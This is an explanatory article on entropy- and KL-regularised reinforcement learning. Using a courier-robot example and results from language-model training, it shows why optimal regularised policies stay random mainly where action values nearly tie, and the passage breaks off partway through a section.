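# Why regularised reinforcement learning leaves policies random only where action values nearly tie

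## Background: policies, action values and the two penalties

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards how to choose its actions. In the plain version, the aim is to collect as much reward as possible, and the best behaviour need not involve any chance. Many current methods add a second term to that aim, called a regulariser, which either gives a bonus for spreading choices over several actions or penalises departures from some reference way of behaving. The best behaviour then normally keeps some randomness, mostly where two or more actions are worth almost the same.

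### A small decision problem

A courier robot stands at a junction with a parcel. It can take the corridor, which completes the delivery at once for a reward of 8, or the lift, which gives no reward and brings it to the upper floor. There it can deliver through the front door for a reward of 10 or the back door for a reward of 6. Any delivery ends the task. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor, γ = 0.9.

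The junction and the upper floor are states, and the corridor, the lift and the two doors are actions. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy gives one action in each state probability 1. The robot's task is a Markov decision process, meaning that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. It is fully observed, since the robot always knows which state it is in.

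An action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An action's value can therefore depend on the policy. The lift is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to a robot that always picks the front door and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 to one that tosses a coin between the doors, while the corridor is worth 8 under any policy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines each action value relative to a policy and calls the values under the best policy "optimal". In the courier's problem, the optimal values at the junction are 9 for the lift and 8 for the corridor. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best, here 1 at the junction and 4 upstairs.

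### Why reward alone never calls for chance

Suppose the robot always uses the front door upstairs and takes the lift with probability p. Its expected return from the junction is 9p + 8(1 − p), or 8 + p. This rises linearly with p, so it is highest at p = 1, when the robot always takes the lift. Each percentage point of probability on the corridor lowers the expected return by 0.01 and brings no benefit. If the corridor's return were 9 instead of 8, the expected return would be the same for every p, and choosing by coin toss would do as well as always taking the lift.

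The same holds in general because the value of a state is a weighted average of its action values:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it. In larger problems, however, the agent may return to the same state, so changing the probabilities there also changes the action values. The policy improvement theorem, which Murphy (2025) proves in *Reinforcement Learning*, covers this case. From any policy, mixed or not, we can build a new one that puts all the probability in each state on an action with the highest value under the old policy. Following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards cannot lower the value of any state, since a maximum has replaced an average. By the same reasoning, following the new policy for two steps or three cannot lower it either, and in the limit the agent follows the new policy throughout. So for every mixed policy,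 some deterministic policy is at least as good. Repeating the procedure keeps raising the values until no change helps. It must stop, because a finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies (the courier has four), and the final policy is optimal.

When a policy chooses actions in several states, its return may not be linear in all the action probabilities together. If the robot takes the lift with probability p and the front door with probability q, its return is 8(1 − p) + p(5.4 + 3.6q). This contains the product of p and q, so it is linear in either probability only when the other is held fixed. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, recover linearity by describing a policy by its occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times that the agent visits each state and takes each action there. The return is then reward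 times occupancy, summed over all state-action pairs. A linear function on the set of possible occupancy measures always has a maximum at a corner, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies.

An optimal policy can mix actions only if their optimal values tie exactly. By a lemma in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), the average of the optimal action values in each state, weighted by any optimal policy's probabilities, equals the maximum in that state. This is possible only if every action the policy takes with positive probability has the maximum value. Conversely, any policy that chooses only maximising actions is optimal, whatever probabilities it gives them.

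RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, calls exact ties potentially "extremely common". Duplicating an action is enough to create one. If the lift has a second call button beside the first, the robot can press either one, or alternate between them in any ratio, for the same return, so reward does not determine the ratio.

All this depends on the agent knowing its state. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) studies agents that act only on their current sensor reading, and guarantees a deterministic choice only for readings that identify the state. Suppose two junctions look identical, but one needs a left turn and the other a right. A robot without memory that always turns left will always fail at one of them. It may do better to choose at random, even without a regulariser, because it lacks the information to tell the junctions apart.

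### Measuring spread and departure

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a policy in a given state,

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A policy that chooses between two actions with 50% probability each has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two actions. At 90% and 10% the entropy is 0.325 nats, and it is zero when one action is certain.

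The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference agree and positive otherwise. A policy that chooses between two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10% has a KL divergence of 0.368 nats from an even reference. The order matters, since swapping the two distributions gives 0.511 nats. The divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an action that the reference rules out, so a policy trained with a KL penalty can never bring back such an action.

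| Probabilities of two actions | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence from 50/50 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0.693 |

### The two regularised objectives

An entropy bonus pays the agent, at every step, for the spread of its policy in the state it has reached. The agent maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

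where rₜ is the reward at step t and E denotes the expectation over everything that may happen. The weight α is the temperature. A KL penalty instead charges the agent at every step for its distance from the reference:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ − β KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|sₜ)) ) ]

Here β is the KL coefficient. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) use this second form in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* and observe that rescaling the rewards can absorb the coefficient. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a coefficient is large or small only relative to the rewards.

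Once these terms count towards the total, action values must include them. A soft action value is the expected future reward plus future bonuses, or minus future penalties. It leaves out the term for the present step, which is the same whichever action the agent draws. Suppose the courier takes the front door 90% of the time and α is 1. The ordinary value of the lift is 0.9 × 9.6 = 8.64. Its soft value is 0.9 × (9.6 + 0.325), or about 8.93, because the lift leads to a state where the policy receives a bonus of 0.325 for its randomness.

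In the table, entropy and divergence from the even split add up to 0.693 in every row. That is the logarithm of 2, and the pattern is general. With n actions the uniform policy gives each a probability of 1/n, so

KL(π ‖ uniform) = log n − H(π)

An entropy bonus of weight α is thus a KL penalty of weight α towards the uniform policy, plus α log n at each step. The added term is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best. Schulman and colleagues therefore treat the KL form as more general. For continuous actions, the equivalence requires a bounded action range, as *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) notes, because no uniform distribution exists over an unbounded range.

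Two objectives that match "up to a constant" at each step can favour different policies when the length of the task depends on the policy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an exercise on whether adding a constant to every reward changes an episodic task such as running a maze. It can, because longer routes collect the constant more often. In the courier's problem, the lift leads to one more decision than the corridor does, so replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty to the uniform policy lowers the value of the lift by 0.9 × 0.693α, or 0.62α, relative to the corridor. With α at 1, that is more than half of the original gap. The two objectives have the same optimal policy if every state offers the same number of actions and the task runs either for ever or for a fixed number of steps.

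With either term, the optimal policy is no longer deterministic. If α is 0.1 and only the entropy at the junction counts, moving 1% of the probability from the lift to the corridor lowers the expected reward by 0.01 and adds an entropy bonus of only 0.0056, so the total falls. Moving one part in 100,000 lowers the reward by 0.00001 and adds about 0.0000125, so the total rises. Entropy rises infinitely steeply as a policy leaves certainty, so moving some small amount of probability improves the total however small α is. *Will it Blend?* (2018) gives the matching result for the KL penalty, that if the reference policy itself mixes actions, the optimal policy is never deterministic for any positive coefficient. How random the optimal policy is depends on the gap in action values divided by the coefficient, according to the Boltzmann formula.

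The bonus also determines how the policy chooses between tied actions. Belomestny and colleagues cite a proof that entropy is a strictly concave function of the occupancy measure, meaning its graph curves downward everywhere and has no straight stretches. Adding it to a linear return therefore leaves a single optimum. For the robot with two identical call buttons, the optimum is to press each equally often.

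### Why designers add these terms

An entropy bonus is usually added to encourage exploration. An agent that settles early on one action stops learning about the others, and the bonus helps delay this. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* lists two further reasons. The bonus encourages an agent to learn several solutions to a task, which can help when the task changes, and it makes the agent somewhat more robust when the real environment differs from the training one. The same paper questions whether the uniform policy is a good target when there are very many possible actions, and explores more informative reference policies.

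Exploration may not be the only reason entropy helps. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) removed the need to explore by giving the learner the exact gradient, the direction in which the return rises fastest. Optimisation was still hard because of the shape of the objective. In some environments, but not all, policies with higher entropy smoothed the objective, connected separate local optima and allowed larger learning steps.

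The main reason to penalise KL divergence from the agent's previous policy is stability. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) uses this penalty to limit the size of each update. Because the reference moves with the policy, the penalty falls to zero once learning has settled on the optimum. It therefore slows learning but does not change the final policy. A fixed reference continues to influence the policy throughout training, so it affects the final policy too. Language-model training often uses a fixed reference model that already writes fluent text, which discourages the policy from producing gibberish that happens to earn a high reward.

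### What "random" means here

For these objectives, a policy is random when the trained rule π(a|s) itself spreads its probability over several actions. This differs from noise added while the agent is acting, as in the common ε-greedy rule, where the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but, with a small probability ε, picks one uniformly at random. Murphy compares this rule with a Boltzmann policy, whose randomness depends on the gap between the estimated values, in a problem with two actions. With ε at 0.1, the ε-greedy agent chooses the better action 95% of the time whether the estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. At a temperature of 1, the Boltzmann policy chooses it almost always in the first case and 55% of the time in the second.

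*Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) distinguishes policy entropy from noise in the policy's parameters, because that noise affects the spread of actions only indirectly, by changing the parameters that produce them. Language models also have a sampling setting, also called temperature, that flattens or sharpens their probabilities during text generation. This setting adjusts the probabilities of a trained model, whereas α and β help determine what those probabilities are during training.

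## How the Boltzmann policy was derived

The Boltzmann formula is older than reinforcement learning. Physicists used it to describe how particles spread over energy levels, and psychologists reached the same formula in a theory of human choice. Between 1991 and 2017, reinforcement learning researchers went from adding entropy as a heuristic to deriving the exact policy that is optimal under an entropy bonus or KL penalty.

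### Before reinforcement learning

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy as a general rule of statistical inference. It applies when we know a few averages of an uncertain quantity but not its distribution. Of the distributions that agree with those averages, the rule selects the one with the highest entropy, because any other would assume something we do not know. According to Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, the idea grew out of Jaynes's reading of Claude Shannon's information theory and gave entropy in thermodynamics and in communication a common foundation. When the known average is an energy, the rule gives a state with energy E a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the temperature in units of energy.

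Replacing energy with the negative of the action value gives the Boltzmann policy. But Jaynes started from a known average and solved for the temperature, while the designer of a learning agent usually sets the temperature, and the average reward follows from it. Jaynes's probabilities also describe an observer's ignorance, whereas a policy's probabilities determine what the agent does. The argument that maximum entropy gives an unbiased guess therefore does not by itself justify acting at random.

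The psychologist R. Duncan Luce came to the formula in 1959 through a condition on choices. Luce's choice axiom requires the options that remain on a menu to keep their relative probabilities when others drop out. If a person takes the stairs 50% of the time, the lift 30% and the ramp 20%, then closing the stairs should leave the lift and the ramp at 60% and 40%. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, restates Luce's main result. The axiom holds exactly when every option i has a positive number vᵢ such that the probability of choosing it from a menu S is

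P(i from S) = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ

with the sum running over the options in S. Only the ratios of these numbers matter. Economists know the rule as the multinomial logit model, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, point out. Writing vᵢ as exp(uᵢ/α) turns it into a Boltzmann formula, but Luce's axiom does not say that uᵢ has to be a reward or a value. That link needs a further assumption.

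Yellott also studied choosers who add independent random noise to the worth of each option and take the option with the largest total. Their choices satisfy Luce's axiom if the noise follows the double exponential distribution, now usually called the Gumbel distribution. Other noise distributions can also satisfy the axiom when people only compare pairs, but Yellott proved that only the Gumbel distribution does when the experiment also includes triples. A Boltzmann policy therefore chooses each action with the same probability as an agent that observes each value with independent Gumbel noise and always picks the largest.

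Entropy was first used in reinforcement learning as a practical aid. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested several learning rules for neural networks that had to find a function's maximum. One variant sought to maximise entropy, and it did especially well on tasks with a hierarchical structure.

### The best policy for a single step

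Consider one state with fixed action values Q(a), a reference policy π_ref and a KL coefficient β. The agent wants the policy that maximises

J(π) = Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − β Σₐ π(a) log [π(a) / π_ref(a)]

The probabilities must add up to 1. To enforce this, we add the term λ(1 − Σₐ π(a)), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that we choose at the end so that the constraint holds. At the maximum, a small change in any one probability must leave the whole expression unchanged. Differentiating with respect to π(a) gives

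Q(a) − β log [π(a) / π_ref(a)] − β − λ = 0

and solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β) × exp(−1 − λ/β)

The last factor is the same for every action, so its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1. We can replace it by dividing by the total:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_b π_ref(b) exp(Q(b)/β)

This is the Boltzmann policy with a reference policy. The KL penalty makes J strictly concave, so the solution is the unique maximum. The derivation needed no separate constraint to keep probabilities from being negative, because exponentials are always positive.

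Schulman and colleagues reach the same answer without a multiplier, by rewriting the objective as

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*. Any other policy lowers the regularised objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from the Boltzmann policy.

With n actions and a uniform reference, every π_ref(a) is 1/n and cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. Writing α for the coefficient, we get the policy that is optimal under an entropy bonus:

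π*(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/α)

Machine-learning researchers call this function of the values a softmax.

Taking the ratio of two actions' probabilities removes Z, and taking logarithms then gives the most useful form of the result:

log [π*(a) / π*(b)] = log [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] + [Q(a) − Q(b)] / β

Under the Boltzmann policy, the log-odds between two actions equal their log-odds under the reference policy plus the difference in their values divided by the regularisation coefficient. The values of other actions do not affect these odds, and neither does adding a constant to every value. If the two actions have equal values, their odds are the same as under the reference policy.

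On the courier's upper floor, the front door is worth 10 and the back door 6. With an entropy bonus and α at 1, the log-odds are 4, so the robot is about 55 times as likely to use the front door as the back door, and uses it 98.2% of the time. If the bonus is replaced by a KL penalty, with β at 1 and a reference policy that uses the back door nine times in ten, the reference adds log(1/9), or about −2.2, to the log-odds. That lowers them to 1.8, and the robot uses the front door 86% of the time. Under the same penalty, if the front door were worth only 2.2 more than the back door, the robot would use each door half the time.

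### Paths towards a many-step solution

In most tasks the value of an action depends on later choices, which are themselves random under a regularised policy. Emanuel Todorov found a class of problems in 2006 where this becomes surprisingly easy. The agent in these "linearly solvable" problems has no separate list of actions. It chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, and it pays for moving them away from the passive dynamics, meaning the way the system would drift if nobody controlled it. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, which uses this set-up to model animals, writes the net reward at each step as

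r(s) − KL(π(·|s) ‖ p(·|s))

where r(s) is the reward for being in state s and p is the passive dynamics. This is a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1. The one-step result therefore gives the highest attainable value, without discounting, as

V(s) = r(s) + log Σ_s′ p(s′|s) exp(V(s′))

where s′ stands for a possible next state. If z(s) is the exponential of V(s), the equation becomes

z(s) = exp(r(s)) Σ_s′ p(s′|s) z(s′)

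The unknown values of z are now only multiplied by known numbers and added up. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* explains, for a robot navigation task, that Todorov's formulation turns the non-linear Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of its successors, into a linear one. Standard linear algebra can then solve it. The formulation is restrictive, though. A discount factor γ would raise z(s′) to the power γ, making the equation non-linear again, and few real agents can set next-state probabilities freely.

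*Soft Q(λ)* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) traces today's entropy-regularised methods back to Todorov's work and to related control theory by Hilbert Kappen from 2005. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum entropy to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from observed behaviour. They used it to choose among the many policies that can explain the same demonstrations. *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026) stresses that entropy here resolves an ambiguity about an expert's behaviour and is more than a source of noise. This is close to Jaynes's original use, since the probabilities again describe what an observer can infer.

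Ziebart's 2010 thesis developed the idea into maximum causal entropy, where each action may depend only on what the agent has seen so far. Schulman and colleagues credit the thesis with showing that the optimal policy is proportional to the exponential of the action value when the return includes entropy.

### The soft Bellman equation

To extend the one-step derivation to many steps, we let Q be the soft action value, which already counts future penalties. Once the agent has taken an action, the best it can still collect is the optimal value of the next state. Each state then poses a one-step problem with known values, and the solution is

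Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)]

V*(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q*(s, a)/β)

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and E the average over the next states s′ that may follow action a in state s. V*(s) is the highest expected total of reward minus penalties from s onwards, including the penalty for the present choice. It is β log Z from the one-step problem. Substituting it into the equation for Q* gives the soft Bellman equation. Under an entropy bonus, the value is

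V*(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q*(s, a)/α)

which mathematicians call a log-sum-exp.

The ordinary Bellman equation uses the largest action value where the soft equation uses the log-sum-exp. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that the soft equation becomes the ordinary one as the temperature α goes to zero. At any positive temperature, the log-sum-exp exceeds the largest value. The difference is at most α log n for n actions, and it equals α log n when all the action values tie. With a reference policy, the log-sum-exp never exceeds the largest value, because it weights the exponentials by the reference probabilities, which add up to 1.

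The courier can solve its problem backwards. With α at 1, the upper floor has a soft value of log(e¹⁰ + e⁶), or 10.018. After discounting, the lift has a soft value of 9.016, compared with 8 for the corridor. The log-odds of choosing the lift at the junction are therefore 1.016, so the robot takes it 73% of the time.

A task with loops has no last state to work backwards from. An algorithm can instead start with any guess for the values and apply the soft Bellman equation repeatedly. If two guesses differ by at most 1 in every state, their log-sum-exps also differ by at most 1, and discounting reduces the difference to at most γ. The guesses therefore converge to a single solution whenever γ is below 1.

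Without the condition on γ, the soft Bellman equation may lack a finite solution. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, considers discount factors that depend on the action and may exceed 1, as for an investment that compounds. In one example, a single state offers a safe action with a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a risky action with a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2. An agent that maximises reward alone always chooses the safe action and collects 20 in total. A Boltzmann agent must give the risky action some probability, and at temperatures above about 2.6 this probability is high enough that the equation has no finite solution.

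With ordinary discounting, lowering the temperature never reduces the reward that the optimal policy collects. Pitis's proof compares the optimal policies at two temperatures. Each policy scores at least as well as the other on the objective for its own temperature, and adding these two inequalities shows that the higher-temperature policy has at least as much total entropy. Since the lower-temperature policy has no more entropy but scores at least as well on its own objective, it must collect at least as much reward.

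### Soft Q-learning and the 2017 papers

An agent usually has to learn without knowing the probabilities of next states. After each step, soft Q-learning moves its estimated value for the action just taken towards r + γV(s′), where V is calculated from the estimated action values by the log-sum-exp. Roy Fox and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, called G-learning, in 2015. In 2017, Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced a version for continuous actions that uses neural networks.

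Nachum and colleagues noticed that the optimal values and probabilities satisfy a stronger condition than the soft Bellman equation suggests. When each action leads to a definite next state,

V*(s) = r(s, a) + γV*(s′) − α log π*(a|s)

for every action, including poor ones. For the courier upstairs, the front door gives 10 plus 0.018, and the back door gives 6 plus 4.018. Both come to 10.018. What a poor action lacks in reward, its small probability makes up exactly in the last term. In the ordinary Bellman equation, by contrast, only the best actions attain the value of the state.

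Because the condition holds for every action, it also holds along any sequence of actions when we chain the steps together. Its converse holds as well, in that a policy and a set of values that satisfy the condition everywhere must be optimal. Nachum and colleagues used this to build Path Consistency Learning, an algorithm that reduces violations of the condition along recorded paths. It can learn from old data and from sequences that the present policy would rarely produce. In their experiments it significantly outperformed strong actor-critic and Q-learning methods on several benchmarks. (An actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, together with a value estimate, the critic.)

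Schulman and colleagues used the Boltzmann formula to connect Q-learning, which adjusts estimates of action values, with policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly. For a Boltzmann policy, the action value equals the state value plus β log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)], so changing the values also changes the policy. They proved that, if the agent draws its actions from its current Boltzmann policy, the gradient of the soft Q-learning error splits into a policy gradient and a term that corrects the state value. They then built a Q-learning method that, on Atari games, closely matched the learning dynamics of A3C, an actor-critic method from 2016, without ε-greedy exploration.

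### Two meanings of "entropy regularisation"

A3C uses an entropy bonus in a more limited way. Its policy update includes the gradient of the entropy in the current state, which pushes the policy there towards more even probabilities. But its critic, as Nachum and colleagues describe it, estimates only the expected reward. An action therefore gets no credit for the policy's entropy in the states it leads to, whereas the objectives behind soft Q-learning and Path Consistency Learning include that later entropy.

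Suppose the ten doors on the upper floor are worth 10 each, the corridor downstairs is worth 9, and α is 1. If only reward counts, the lift and the corridor are equally good, since 0.9 × 10 = 9.

- With a bonus for the current state only, the critic values both at 9. The robot takes the lift half the time.
- If future entropy counts, the ten equal doors add log 10, or 2.3, to the value of the upper floor. After discounting, the lift is worth 11.07, and the robot takes it 89% of the time.

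If each state's policy can vary freely, an A3C-style update also settles on Boltzmann probabilities, but they depend on ordinary action values instead of soft ones. The log-odds formula has the same form but uses a different action-value gap. A researcher who knows only that an agent used "entropy regularisation" therefore cannot tell which states it will favour. With a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, which gives no bonus for the extra doors, the robot would again take the lift half the time.

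### Pitis's axioms

The derivations so far assume an entropy bonus, but other concave bonuses also give workable versions of the soft Bellman equation. Under some of them, the policy gives poor actions a probability of exactly zero. Pitis asks which principles would make the Boltzmann policy the only acceptable one.

One obstacle is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory of expected utility, whose independence axiom makes a lottery worth the weighted average of its outcomes. A courier that uses the front door 98.2% of the time should then value the upper floor at 9.928, but the soft value is 10.018, which is higher by the entropy bonus of 0.090. Pitis removes the conflict by applying the axioms of expected utility only to randomness in the environment, while the agent follows a deterministic plan. When the agent chooses, having the choice may be worth something extra. Separate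 axioms cover that case, and "IIA" in their names stands for "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | The agent ranks lotteries over deterministic plans by their expected utility |
| Dynamic consistency | Its ranking of two plans that share a first action agrees with its ranking of what follows |
| Policy IIA | The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the gap in their values |
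| Value IIA | An action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action disappeared |
| Policy monotonicity | A better action is more likely |
| Value monotonicity | Improving an action never lowers the value of the state |

Pitis also assumes that there are at least three actions and that the agent averages over chance in the usual way when the next state offers a choice. Under these assumptions, an agent satisfies the axioms if and only if, at some positive temperature, it follows a Boltzmann policy and its values obey the soft Bellman equation.

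Policy IIA and policy monotonicity are enough to determine the shape of the policy. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of two actions' probabilities when their values differ by d. Suppose the value gap is d₁ between actions a and b, and d₂ between b and c. The probability ratio of a to c must equal the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. This argument, which goes back to Luce, doesn't determine how states are valued. An agent could choose actions by a softmax and still value states by average reward, as A3C's critic does.

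Value IIA closes that gap, and Pitis acknowledges that it is a strong assumption that does much of the work. Let f(p) be the loss from removing an action that the agent takes with probability p. We can build a menu of three actions by adding the second and then the third, or the third and then the second, and the final value must be the same. Together with a similar condition for two actions, this leaves only one possibility:

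f(p) = −α log(1 − p)

Removing the courier's front door, for example, must lower the menu's value by −log(0.018), or 4.018, which is the drop from 10.018 to the 6 that the back door offers alone. Summing such terms over a whole menu gives the log-sum-exp and, with it, the entropy bonus.

A critic can reject Value IIA by denying that a choice among equal options has any value. Suppose ten doors each give a reward of 10. If a state's value is its average reward, closing one door loses nothing, and the same is true if there are only two doors. Yet the agent would use each door 10% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, and Value IIA does not allow equal losses to go with different probabilities. Pitis offers two substitutes for the axiom, one of which requires a small rise in an action's value to raise the state's value in proportion to the action's probability. Given the other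 assumptions, both are equivalent to Value IIA, so they are unlikely to persuade anyone who objects to its consequences. Pitis concedes that the theorem assumes choice has value and does not explain why.

Policy IIA is also open to doubt, most clearly when actions are near-duplicates. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among 11 equally valuable responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann policy with an entropy bonus gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability and the one distinct response 9%. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, and they usually address it by grouping similar options and choosing among the groups first. Thompson sampling, a common exploration method that draws a plausible value for each action and picks the action with the highest, violates Policy IIA even without duplicates. In one of Pitis's examples, it picks one action three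 times as often as another, but only twice as often once a third is available. Someone who finds Thompson sampling reasonable has little reason to treat Policy IIA as a requirement of rationality.

With only two actions, the axioms do not determine that the function is exponential, much as Yellott found that choices between pairs alone do not determine the noise distribution. For a KL penalty, the corresponding axiom would have to include the reference odds, as the log-odds formula does, and it would not determine which reference to use. The axioms do not determine the temperature either, so the designer has to set it or use an automatic rule like the one in soft actor-critic.

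## How close action values must be for randomness to remain

With an entropy bonus, the log-odds between two actions equal the gap in their soft values divided by the temperature α. Only this ratio matters, so we can measure gaps in temperatures. For example, if α is 0.5, a gap of 1 is two temperatures. The table gives the optimal policy for a choice between two actions. Its last column shows how much value the policy loses on average by sometimes taking the worse action.

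| Gap (temperatures) | Better action | Worse action | Entropy (nats) | Value lost per choice (temperatures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Randomness fades gradually as the gap between the two action values grows. A gap of half the temperature leaves 96% of the maximum entropy, a gap of three times the temperature leaves 28%, and a gap of five times leaves 6%. The expected loss of value from this randomness peaks at 0.28 times the temperature, when the gap is about 1.3 times the temperature. The loss is lower at smaller gaps because the worse action is almost as good, and at larger gaps because the policy rarely chooses it.

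From about 2017, researchers applied entropy bonuses to deep learning tasks that differed widely in their rewards, numbers of actions and control speeds. A gap between action values that is large in one task can be negligible in another.

### The scale of the rewards

Multiplying every reward by c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the temperature α by c, because c × reward + α × entropy equals c × [reward + (α/c) × entropy].

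With the temperature α at 1, the courier robot uses the front door, worth 10, rather than the back door, worth 6, 98.2% of the time. If its owner records the same rewards in units ten times as large, the doors are worth 1 and 0.6. The gap between them falls from 4 times α to 0.4 times α, and the robot uses the front door only 60% of the time, although its task is the same. With α fixed, changing the units leaves the probabilities the same only if the two values are exactly equal.

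In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change the optimal policy. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contrasts this with learning with an entropy bonus, where the reward scale needs tuning for each environment and a poor choice can drastically degrade performance. This sensitivity is one reason to adjust the temperature automatically, as soft actor-critic does.

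### Many poor actions can outweigh one good one

Suppose that the best action competes with N others, each worse by a gap d. Every alternative has exp(−d/α) times the probability of the best action, so the best action's probability is

1 / (1 + N exp(−d/α))

| Number of alternatives | Best action's share at a gap of 5 temperatures | Gap needed for a 99% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 4.6 temperatures |
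| 10 | 93.7% | 6.9 temperatures |
| 1,000 | 12.9% | 11.5 temperatures |
| 50,000 | 0.3% | 15.4 temperatures |

If the best action's value exceeds an alternative's by five times the temperature, the policy is 148 times as likely to choose the best action as that alternative. With 50,000 such alternatives, however, the policy is more than 300 times as likely to choose one of them as the best action. The gap needed to give the best action a fixed probability grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, increasing by 2.3 times the temperature for every tenfold increase in that number.

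Language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, with a reward for correct answers and an entropy bonus. With a coefficient of 0.005, the model's probabilities for the first token of an answer were nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary by step 40, and its text was largely meaningless. A coefficient of 0.001 avoided this. But the bonus brought little benefit in their main comparison, where the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% with ordinary entropy regularisation and 44.2% without it. Jiang and colleagues attribute these problems to the size of the vocabulary and the length of the answers, since one odd token makes the next ones more uncertain.

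What matters is the number of poor actions relative to good ones. If every action had ten identical copies, the copies of the best action would together keep the same share. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives a bound on lost reward that reflects this. For responses of H tokens from a vocabulary of size |A|, of which |A*| responses are optimal, the entropy bonus can cost up to

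α log(|A|ᴴ / |A*|)

plus a term for imperfect optimisation. This is α times the logarithm of the number of possible responses per optimal one. For a single correct response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it comes to about 1,150α. If the most that a response can earn is 1, the bound guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.0009. It is a worst case, so a larger coefficient may still do no harm.

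Shen also tested an artificial problem with 100,000 actions. The entropy bonus improved learning when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when only one or five were. Both papers therefore compute the entropy over only the most probable tokens, so the policy gets no bonus for spreading probability over nonsense. Jiang and colleagues also apply the regulariser only where the model is most uncertain, and hold entropy near its starting level. Their method raised the average score to 46.1%.

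### Small risks add up over a long run

With two actions and a gap of five temperatures, a policy errs 0.7% of the time at each step, so over 100 such steps about 49% of runs contain at least one error. Keeping 99% of those runs free of errors requires a gap of 9.2 temperatures. With 50,000 equally poor alternatives at each of 1,000 steps, the same target requires a gap of about 22 temperatures.

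In the 100-step example, errors reduce value by an average of 3.3 temperatures per run, but the entropy bonus adds 4.0, so making them increases the regularised objective. The actual harm an error does is irrelevant to this result, because the policy depends only on the penalty in the reward function. If a designer sets the penalty for a crash at five temperatures, the optimal policy will crash in about half of such runs.

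### Future entropy can make or break a tie

The gap in soft values has a reward part and an entropy part. For two actions a and b,

[Q(a) − Q(b)] / α = ΔR/α + ΔH

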